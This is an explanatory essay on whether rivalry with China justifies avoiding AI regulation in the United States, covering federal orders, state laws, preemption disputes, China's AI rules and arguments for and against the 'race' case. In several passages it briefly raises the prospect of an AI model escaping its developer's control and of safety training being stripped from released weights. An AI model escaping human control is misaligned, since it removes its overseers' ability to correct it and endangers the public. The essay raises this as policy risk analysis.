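# Does competition with China justify avoiding AI regulation? The American argument and China's own system of AI rules

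## What the dispute is about

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American politicians and companies disagree about how competition with China should affect regulation at home. Some make the *race argument*, which holds that the United States should avoid or delay AI rules because even modest ones would slow American firms and help China overtake it. Critics answer that the country can regulate AI much as it regulates medicines or cars and still compete. China itself has had binding AI rules since 2022, and chatbots there must pass an official review before companies can offer them to the public.

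The race argument rests on three premises: an American lead will last long enough to be worth protecting, rules cause real delay, and being first makes the country safer. Someone who accepts all three still has to say which policy follows, because people use the argument to defend having no AI rules, having weaker rules, or refusing agreements with China. To defend having no rules, one must believe that every rule, however light, does more harm through delay than good through protection. The case for weaker rules requires this to be true of only some rules. The case for refusing agreements depends largely on whether China would keep them. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) criticize talk of a race for obscuring these choices and making deregulation look necessary.

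### Frontier models and open weights

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Lawmakers usually define the category by the amount of computation used in training, because they can measure it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any substantial later modification, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). More models will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, and the bill would let a Commerce Department official raise it. It is harder to fix the threshold's other problem, which is that it can miss fairly strong models trained with less computation. Developers can make such models by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

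An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Chinese companies release many of their models this way. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and a rule that applies to the developer's own website or app does not apply to them.

### Five kinds of governance

People use "AI governance" for at least five things, and the race argument bears on them very unequally.

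Laws against fraud, invasion of privacy and harm to children mostly concern what people do with AI products. A state that forbids chatbots from sending sexual messages to children does not delay the training of new models, and politicians who worry about China often accept this. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that with fifty different state laws America would "regulate ourselves into falling behind China". In the same statement, included in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, she praised the bill for leaving states and parents able to protect children. The argument about China is stronger when a consumer law also applies to the company that built the model, because that company may then have to meet different requirements in different states.

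Transparency and testing duties fall on the few companies that train frontier models. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a company would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when deploying it, but no official would have to approve the report first. Writing the report takes staff time, but it delays a release only if the company would otherwise have released the model before finishing the work. The strength of the race argument therefore depends on how much these duties slow a company down.

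The argument applies directly to licensing and to limits on the speed of development. Section 8 of the same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, and to which a model materially contributes in certain ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Someone who thinks three months could decide the contest with China has reason to fear that power, although the bill reserves it for emergencies.

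Competition with China is also used to justify one kind of regulation, export controls. These cost American firms customers, but people who worry about the race often favor them because they are meant to slow China. In 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, out of concern that adversaries could get past its safeguards. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* suggests that this may have backfired somewhat by pushing companies and governments abroad to look at open Chinese models, which no such order can restrict.

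International agreements are different again because they bind both countries. Some place no requirements on AI developers. In Lima in November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty to slow the training of frontier models would be far more demanding. If both countries complied, neither would gain an advantage over the other, so the race argument against such a treaty is mostly about cheating and how to detect it.

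### American law in December 2026

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) described Congress as lacking a consensus and President Donald Trump as still opposed to regulation. The country instead has presidential orders, which direct federal agencies, and a growing number of state laws, which bind companies.

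In January 2025, Trump rescinded a Biden order that had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies. Days later he issued an order on American leadership in AI, directing federal officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development. That July, the White House released an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". As Arbel and Tokson recount, the plan made dominance in that race the primary goal.

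States moved the other way. The best-known of their laws is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers. Developers do not need permission to release a model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closely related statutes.

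### The fight over preemption

*Preemption* is a federal act or order that blocks or overrides state laws on the same matter. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can expressly preempt state law by statute. Courts can also find that federal law implicitly preempts a state law that conflicts with it. It is much more doubtful that a president or an agency can preempt state law without authority from a statute. Since 2025, the administration has tried several routes to preemption.

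The most sweeping attempt was in Congress, where Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a 2025 budget bill. Lobbyists for the moratorium invoked the race with China. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language with the same aim by November. Congress did not enact that either.

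Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers what followed through the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that has opposed each step. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order's design somewhat supports him, since the task force has to sue and needs a judge to rule against a state's law.

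The administration got some of what it wanted in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026 that relies on notices to the people affected. EPIC said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC denies that the agency has this power, and as of late November no court had settled the matter.

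Meanwhile, the White House had asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a preemption bill. According to LawAI, a legal institute, Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in hacking. On June 4 the two released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) judged that this wording could override all three state frontier laws. The draft would also have placed federal duties on developers, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says include transparency, incident reports,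 whistleblower protection and independent verification.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same pair introduced in July, would narrow the preemption. States could not put new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors and control over their own purchasing. In return, some of the federal duties would be heavier than California's. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would undergo a yearly audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it would also have to retain an independent body with access to its unredacted records at any time. Fines for breaking these duties would run up to $1 million per violation per day.

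Preemption and deregulation are separate questions, though people often argue for them together. Fifty conflicting laws are a reason to want a single law, but that law could be strict. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the sponsors' case for a uniform standard in these terms. On November 19 Trahan also called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. That would please states like California, but it would give up much of the uniformity that companies want from preemption. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced and had seen no further action by September.

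### The June 2026 order

The main federal step on frontier models is voluntary. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses that test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so the order defines the frontier by hacking ability rather than computation. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

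Worry about competitiveness influenced this order. Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hinder the United States in AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the two texts and reports that the rejected draft allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. Asia Society reports that some people see even the voluntary version as the start of a licensing regime. For now, that fear seems to be about later steps, since a company can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

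The testing expertise is elsewhere in the government, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are also voluntary, and the center cannot stop a release.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027 (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). The FRONTIER Act and other pending bills will lapse then if the old Congress does not pass them. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a stronger successor to the FRONTIER Act within months, perhaps with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and with narrower preemption. This forecast, made by one journalist the morning after the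 vote, assumed that Democrats would hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even with 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Both totals also fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump can veto any federal AI law (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

### Who regulates AI in China

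Several Chinese agencies share the work of governing AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees online content, algorithms and data, and runs the filing system that generative AI services must pass before public release. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, handles investment and computing infrastructure. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes much of the technical guidance, including a framework on AI risks that it issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The police, the science ministry and the foreign ministry also have roles. Binding rules date from 2022, when the CAC's regulation of recommendation algorithms took effect. Asia Society finds that China, like the United States, still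 has no agency with both the skill to judge the dangers of a frontier model and the authority to act on them.

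## The case that regulation would help China overtake the United States

Supporters usually make the race argument a piece at a time, in speeches, hearings and letters to officials. Put in order, the pieces form five steps:

1. AI will decide which countries hold economic and military power.
2. The lead lasts, so a country that wins it can keep it.
3. Rules cause real delay, enough to let China catch up.
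4. Being first makes the country safer, even allowing for the risks of building AI quickly.
5. The United States should therefore put off rules until it has secured its lead.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, isolated the three middle premises to attack them. Abiri's summary of the conclusion, "win first, tidy up later", is unfriendly but useful because it shows that the argument is about timing, so someone can accept every step and still want strict AI rules eventually.

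### Why second place might be worth little

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, opened a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" on May 8, 2025, by saying, "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st-century global order" (full statement in Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). In an interview later that day, he said the winner would "dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

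Most industries do not work like this. A country with the world's second-best car industry still sells many cars. Supporters of the race argument give two reasons for thinking AI is an exception.

One argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the argument, describes three ideas that spread among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning dominance that rivals could not undo.

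This reasoning depends on progress speeding up. In a March submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) wrote that improving a model takes less and less calendar time, and that steady gains in intelligence bring benefits that grow faster than exponentially. If a Chinese developer always stays six months behind an American one and capability doubles once a year, the American models are about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every three months, they are four times as capable, although the gap in months is the same. Capability is not really a single number, but the example shows how a short lead could become a large one. AI systems that research their own successors might cause such acceleration, and the leader would have them first.

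In its submission, OpenAI also estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. This favors followers, because a country one year behind could run last year's best models cheaply and in large numbers. The lead would be decisive only if the newest models could do something that no number of copies of the older ones could do.

Some supporters have described what the winner would do with its advantage. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that an "entente" of allied countries build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips. Under his plan, authoritarian governments could share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, but would face armed forces strengthened by AI if they refused. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that the survival of the free world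 depended on beating China to AGI.

Adoption is the other reason to expect a lasting lead, and it does not depend on AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar, said that winning means the world "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Cruz's hearing that worldwide adoption would do more than anything else to decide the race. On this view, the lead lasts because a government that has trained its staff and built its software around one country's chips and models may not find a slightly better product from elsewhere worth the trouble of switching. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, feared "another Huawei", referring to the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment whose systems Americans later wanted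 to remove.

These two accounts lead to different policies. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Sacks would rather see Chinese AI running on American chips than push China to make its own. They also make different rules look dangerous. Rules that slow training threaten a lead in AGI, while rules about what companies may sell and where are the greater threat to a lead in adoption. At the hearing, Cruz's example of the second kind was a Biden administration rule on exporting chips and model weights, which he said would have handed key markets to China.

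### The fear of Chinese terms

Much of the argument that the United States would be safer if it led in AI rests on what China's government might do if it won the race. In a September 2025 article reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, Cruz warned of "a global order where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion". Vice President JD Vance had made a similar point at the Paris AI summit that February, saying that hostile foreign adversaries had already used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*.

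China could set terms for other countries without conquering them. People who ask a Chinese model political questions may get answers that suit the Communist Party. OpenAI warned that the party could compel DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law requires the company to hand over user data on request. It called such systems "autocratic, authoritarian AI" and offered American "democratic AI" as the alternative. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in 2026, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

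A harder argument to answer is that American rules restrain American companies, so if powerful AI is coming regardless, slowing down at home would leave the danger in the world and give China more control over it. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years, but he opposed a pause, arguing that it would hand power to adversaries with different values. Cruz expressed the same preference more crudely on his podcast, where, according to GovTech, he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese."

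This reasoning is good against harm that a rival government would do with better AI, but much weaker against accidents and misuse involving American systems. If an American model escapes its developer's control, being a year ahead of China's models doesn't make it less dangerous, and haste could make the escape more likely.

### How rules would cost the lead

Cruz's evidence that rules cause delay came mostly from the history of the internet. He told the hearing that Washington regulated lightly in the 1990s, while Europe regulated heavily. Congress deregulated telecommunications in 1996, and in 1998 it imposed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes so that state laws would not divide up online commerce. By his account, the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. European firms receive 6 percent of the world's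 funding for AI startups, about a tenth of what American firms get.

The comparison with Europe is weaker evidence against regulation than Cruz suggested. He attributed virtually all of the difference in growth to technology and shale, and digital regulation does not explain the shale boom. Europe also differs from the United States in its capital markets, languages and energy prices, so regulation may account for only part of the remaining difference. The 1998 moratorium concerned taxes, so it offers little evidence about testing AI models for dangerous abilities. It did supply a precedent, though, and two weeks after the hearing the House passed the budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

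Vance's argument in Paris was about investment and small companies. He warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry" in its early days. In the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he credits America's "open regulatory environment" with encouraging experiments and huge spending on research. He put the world's AI investment in 2028 at roughly $700 billion and expected over half of it to go to the United States. He said that Europe's data protection law leaves smaller firms with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some have blocked European users. This is a plausible account of how rules hurt small companies, but it applies less well to frontier developers, which have large legal departments.

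OpenAI argued more specifically that state AI laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so China gains whenever a state passes a burdensome law. It called this "regulatory arbitrage". The argument is partly right, because California cannot enforce its laws against a developer that sells only in China, and would struggle to enforce them against the Chinese developer of an open-weight model that Californians have already downloaded. But a Chinese company that sells its service in California also has to obey the state's laws or leave the market.

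The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported regulation at a Senate hearing in 2023. But in May 2025 he told Cruz's committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". He thought standards from a federal agency were unnecessary but possibly helpful, and he endorsed "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". People can measure whether a given rule slows developers down, but Cruz's opening statement did not estimate any delay in weeks or months.

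Companies have an interest in making this argument. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Transformer also reports, citing *The New Yorker*, that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Transformer is itself connected to the dispute, because its main funder has close links with Anthropic and backed organizations that favored tighter chip controls. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence of delay from somebody other than the companies that would have to follow the rules, though they don't show whether the argument is right.

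### China in the Senate hearings

The argument was already familiar in Congress before Trump returned to office. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the majority. Leach grouped the witnesses by the interests they represented and sorted passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes. Industry was heavily represented, with ten of the sixteen participants by Leach's count, although Leach's description of the method gives a total of 21 witnesses.

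Three beliefs kept appearing: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building technology that carries the country's values and serves its interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism", and China came up in connection with it. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked senators to balance concerns about national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, cautioned them against "the Chinese model approach", meaning state-driven regulation.

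Gupta and Dally drew the same lesson from very different descriptions of China. In their testimony, Dally described a competitor that could benefit if America restrains itself, and Gupta described a heavy regulator whose example America should avoid. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government can control speech strictly and still help its companies grow. But if China regulates heavily and remains a close competitor, heavy regulation has not ruined its chances, and supporters of the race argument need to explain why lighter rules would do more damage in America than China's rules have done there.

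Leach argues that industry witnesses laid out this way of thinking and senators took it up, but the quotations show only that the two groups talked alike. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried at the first hearing that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's core values. Dally first testified at the third hearing and Gupta at the fifth, so Coons may well have reached his view without them. Leach also chose representative passages instead of counting every mention of China, so the study doesn't show how much of the testimony relied on the race with China.

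### Four versions and what each one needs

Every version of the argument depends on the race being close enough for delay to matter. Other things being equal, a rule lets China overtake the United States only if it delays American AI development by longer than the American lead. A three-week delay matters a great deal to a country that is two weeks ahead and hardly at all to one that is two years ahead, though a two-week lead is hard to describe as lasting. OpenAI told the White House that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", which makes delay look more harmful but also makes the lead look fragile.

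Supporters can avoid this difficulty by assuming that the lead is precarious now, but that whoever first reaches AGI, or first signs up most of the world's customers, will keep it. They can also point out that ten rules causing three-week delays would add up to a delay of about seven months if none of the work overlapped. The argument therefore depends on how far ahead America is and how much time real rules take.

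The White House has come closest to arguing for no AI rules. In January 2025 it dismissed the requirements in Biden's AI order as "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. The AI Action Plan that followed in July calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws, according to Transformer. Trump still opposed regulation in September 2026, despite the June order on voluntary testing.

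Even the strongest opponents of regulation allow exceptions. Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). But *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a sympathetic commentary by Hodges (2025), quotes him as saying that not all safety concerns "go out the window". The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* promotes Cruz's legislation to protect children online alongside his warnings about China.

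Because this version of the argument applies to every AI rule, one useful rule that takes little effort to follow is enough to refute it. A company required to publish a safety plan it has already written, for instance, would lose almost no time. Cruz answers that mild measures lead to severe ones, and he described even official guidance on best practices as part of "a wolf in sheep's clothing". He may be right, but this is a prediction about politics, and it would need support from cases in which light technology rules grew into heavy ones.

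**No patchwork of state laws.** Companies put this version of the argument to the government most often. Google wrote in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global AI competition. It asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, under a "unified national framework", but would accept new rules for particular uses of AI where existing law proved inadequate. OpenAI complained of 781 AI-related state bills that year. It also asked for preemption, but as a reward for companies that joined a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government. Those companies would be shielded from state rules on frontier model security, and the partnership would put no binding duties in their place, which would leave them with close to no rules on frontier model security.

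The number of bills is poor evidence of delay, because most bills never become law and many AI bills have nothing to do with training models. Any delay would depend on how much the enacted laws conflict. The three state frontier laws are closely related, so a developer can probably reuse much of its work from one state in the others. The patchwork argument also depends on Congress passing a national standard when it overrides the states. If Congress overrides them without passing one, the result will be deregulation, which the argument was supposed to offer an alternative to.

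**No rules that China does not match.** DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day in January 2025 that Trump revoked Biden's order. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Unlike a general objection to regulation, this one allows any rule that Chinese developers also have to follow. The argument succeeds only if Chinese developers are freer in ways that affect how fast they can build and release models. Since China already makes public chatbots pass an official review, Sacks's test might permit quite a lot of American regulation. A supporter could reply that the Chinese review is quick or loosely enforced, but would need evidence. It is also unclear why the test should cover rules against fraud or discrimination, which protect Americans whatever China does.

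Abiri reports that Washington has rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore it. This objection applies to agreements that would bind only the side that keeps its word, so it does not explain every refusal to cooperate. Vance declined to sign the final statement of the Paris summit, Deseret News (2025) reported, but that statement did not restrain anyone's development, so a country that ignored it would have gained no advantage.

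Whether this objection defeats a serious agreement depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that China complies, *B* the benefit to the United States if both sides hold back, and *L* its loss if it holds back while China cheats. The agreement is worth making if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* must be greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss would be nine times the benefit, the United States should be more than 90 percent confident that China will comply. Good inspection lowers this threshold, because discovering cheating early reduces *L*. People who expect the first AGI to settle the balance of power will put *L* very high. If they also think that a hurried AGI could escape human control, they have to put *B* very high as well. If *B* and *L* are equal, the probability of compliance only needs to be more than 50 percent.

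## The case that the United States can regulate without waiting for China

Many AI rules would protect Americans whatever China does, unlike a treaty, which is worth little unless China keeps it. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, starts from this point in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026). He replies to people who say the United States should not regulate AI until China does, and his answer depends on the harm a rule would prevent.

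### Harms that stay at home

If smoke from a power plant damages the neighbors' property, they can sue for nuisance whether or not Chinese courts allow similar suits. Sunstein makes the same point about the Clean Air Act. Americans can argue about whether it costs too much, but it protects people in the United States, so its benefits don't depend on Chinese law.

American law already treats AI companies this way. They can be liable for libel, trespass and fraud, and prosecutors can charge them with antitrust crimes. Sunstein imagines an AI commission that would protect things like property and cybersecurity by going somewhat beyond these laws, much as the Federal Trade Commission goes beyond older law. He writes that such a commission might be a bad idea, but if so, mostly for reasons unrelated to China. Part of the industry has asked for something close to this. Leach quotes Christina Montgomery,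 IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asking senators for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

Climate change is a harder comparison, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Sunstein thinks American cuts are probably useful even while China keeps emitting, though many people conclude they are pointless. Burning less coal also reduces pollutants that kill Americans, and every ton avoided slightly reduces the warming Americans will suffer, even if no other country acts.

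He also suspects that domestic rules encourage other countries to reach agreements, though he admits that this needs a longer defense. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are much more pessimistic, arguing that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade deals while using state power to avoid the obligations. If they are right, the hope of prompting an agreement is a poor reason to regulate, but regulation would still have its benefits at home.

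The best reply to Sunstein came from Matt Reardon, in a comment below the essay. Reardon agrees that some AI rules are worthwhile regardless of competition, but says the current debate is about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risk. Those rules would restrict the same work that might let one country win everything once its AI passes some threshold. Emissions do their damage gradually, and economists understand the costs and benefits fairly well, but nobody knows where an AI threshold would be, or whether there is one.

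Reardon is right that the comparison weakens here, because Chinese developers could cause a catastrophe that American rules would not prevent. But American rules could still reduce the total risk. If American developers have a 2 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe and Chinese developers have an independent 2 percent chance, the total risk is just under 4 percent. An American rule that halves the American risk brings the total down to about 3 percent, even if China does nothing. But if the rule also put Chinese developers in the lead, and the pressure of leading raised their risk to 3 percent, the total would return to almost 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the dispute over catastrophic risk depends on how much a rule slows American developers and how much more dangerous the world becomes if Chinese developers lead.

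In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue for unilateral safety efforts even in this case. They accept that a country with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might dominate all the others. But at most one country can win a race to build it, and that country might be China. The race could also start a war, for example if one government feared that a rival's AI could soon find and destroy its nuclear forces. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting those forces, but governments might act on the fear anyway. Finally, the winner could lose control of its own AI and so gain nothing from finishing first.

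A supporter of the race argument can accept all three dangers and still want a careful American developer to lead instead of a careless Chinese one. That position makes sense only if the American developer uses part of its lead to take precautions. If American competitors are close behind, it might not do so unless a rule requires all of them to.

### Testing the three premises

Abiri accepts that AI poses real challenges to national security but argues that deregulation makes them worse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects all three premises of the race argument, although refuting even one would seriously weaken the argument. The quality of the evidence varies greatly from premise to premise.

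Abiri disputes the premise that the American lead in AI will last. Supporters of the premise point to the cost of data centers, American controls on chip exports, and the trouble customers have in switching software. But on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. This happened although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and, in 2024, almost twelve times as much private AI investment. Abiri attributes the narrowing to knowledge spreading through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs, and to falling costs, which let followers achieve more with fewer resources.

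These figures are now out of date, and the second probably exaggerates how far China had caught up. When the best models correctly answer nearly every test question that has a clear answer, a weaker model can match their score without matching their ability. However, Asia Society's newer *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also estimates that the gap between the two countries' frontier models has narrowed, from 12–14 months to roughly two or three.

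Still, a short lead could matter a great deal if it came at the right time. Abiri concedes that giving up rules might be rational if a one-year lead brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defense. The benchmark figures can't rule out that possibility, so the case against the first premise partly depends on the case against the third.

Abiri argues that good rules often speed up innovation rather than delay it. Most of the evidence comes from industries other than AI, and much of it concerns environmental rules. The Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed environmental standards provoke innovations worth more than the cost of complying, and Abiri cites an analysis of 58 studies in its support. Abiri's favorite example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which Abiri credits with the rise of Tesla.

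The comparison with AI is loose. California's rule created demand for a new kind of car, which benefited a company that specialized in it. A rule that developers must test their models for help with bioweapons would create demand for testing, but would not obviously speed up the next model. Environmental law is still good evidence that regulation doesn't usually ruin an industry. One review that Abiri cites found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. But an effect that is small for a carmaker over a decade could still be large for an AI developer if the contest with China is measured in months.

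Abiri's other examples mostly compare good regulation with bad regulation. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, which suggests that regulators work faster with more money and fixed deadlines. Yet a ten-month review of each frontier model would take at least three times as long as the lead that Asia Society estimates. In Britain, financial companies that tested products in a supervised "sandbox" won authorization 40 percent faster than under the usual process, which was also a form of regulation. In AI, IBM reported that adopting common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, but it was describing its own program and not the effect of a law.

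Abiri admits that badly designed rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Abiri sometimes makes. It shows that not every rule would end America's lead, but the delay from each AI rule has to be measured separately.

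**Being first makes the country safer only if the developer keeps control of the model.** This is Abiri's better argument. People who want democracies to build AGI first usually hope to give it democratic values and keep it away from dictators, and both require keeping control of it. Meta's Llama model leaked online in 2023, and researchers have since shown that anyone with a released model's parameters can cheaply remove its safety training. If a much more dangerous model leaks in the same way, the developer that built it first will have armed the country's adversaries.

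Abiri also considers the objection that slowing development would slow safety research, because safety researchers need access to the newest models. The reply is that rules can restrict risky work without stopping research. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California after voluntarily pausing some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed on stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, and the research continued. This is a useful precedent, though those scientists had chosen to restrain themselves and had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

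Abiri is less convincing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a leader's advantages compound while its safety discoveries help everybody. On this view, a cautious country funds research that its reckless rival can use without paying for it. Abiri answers that early regulation of nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied, and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention. But because that convention is a treaty, it may be a good model for an agreement with China, and it offers little evidence on whether the United States should restrain itself alone.

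### A race without a finish line

In their *Lawfare* article, Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race altogether. Military AI has no endpoint comparable to putting the first person on the Moon, and rivals have usually copied new weapons quickly. Asia Society cites the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years, as an example of such copying. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival permanently, whether by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research, or by threatening annihilation. They think policymakers who want this should say so publicly. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also denies that either country can achieve true dominance in technology.

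Arbel and Tokson add that a leading country can help the country behind it by moving faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a leader's model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

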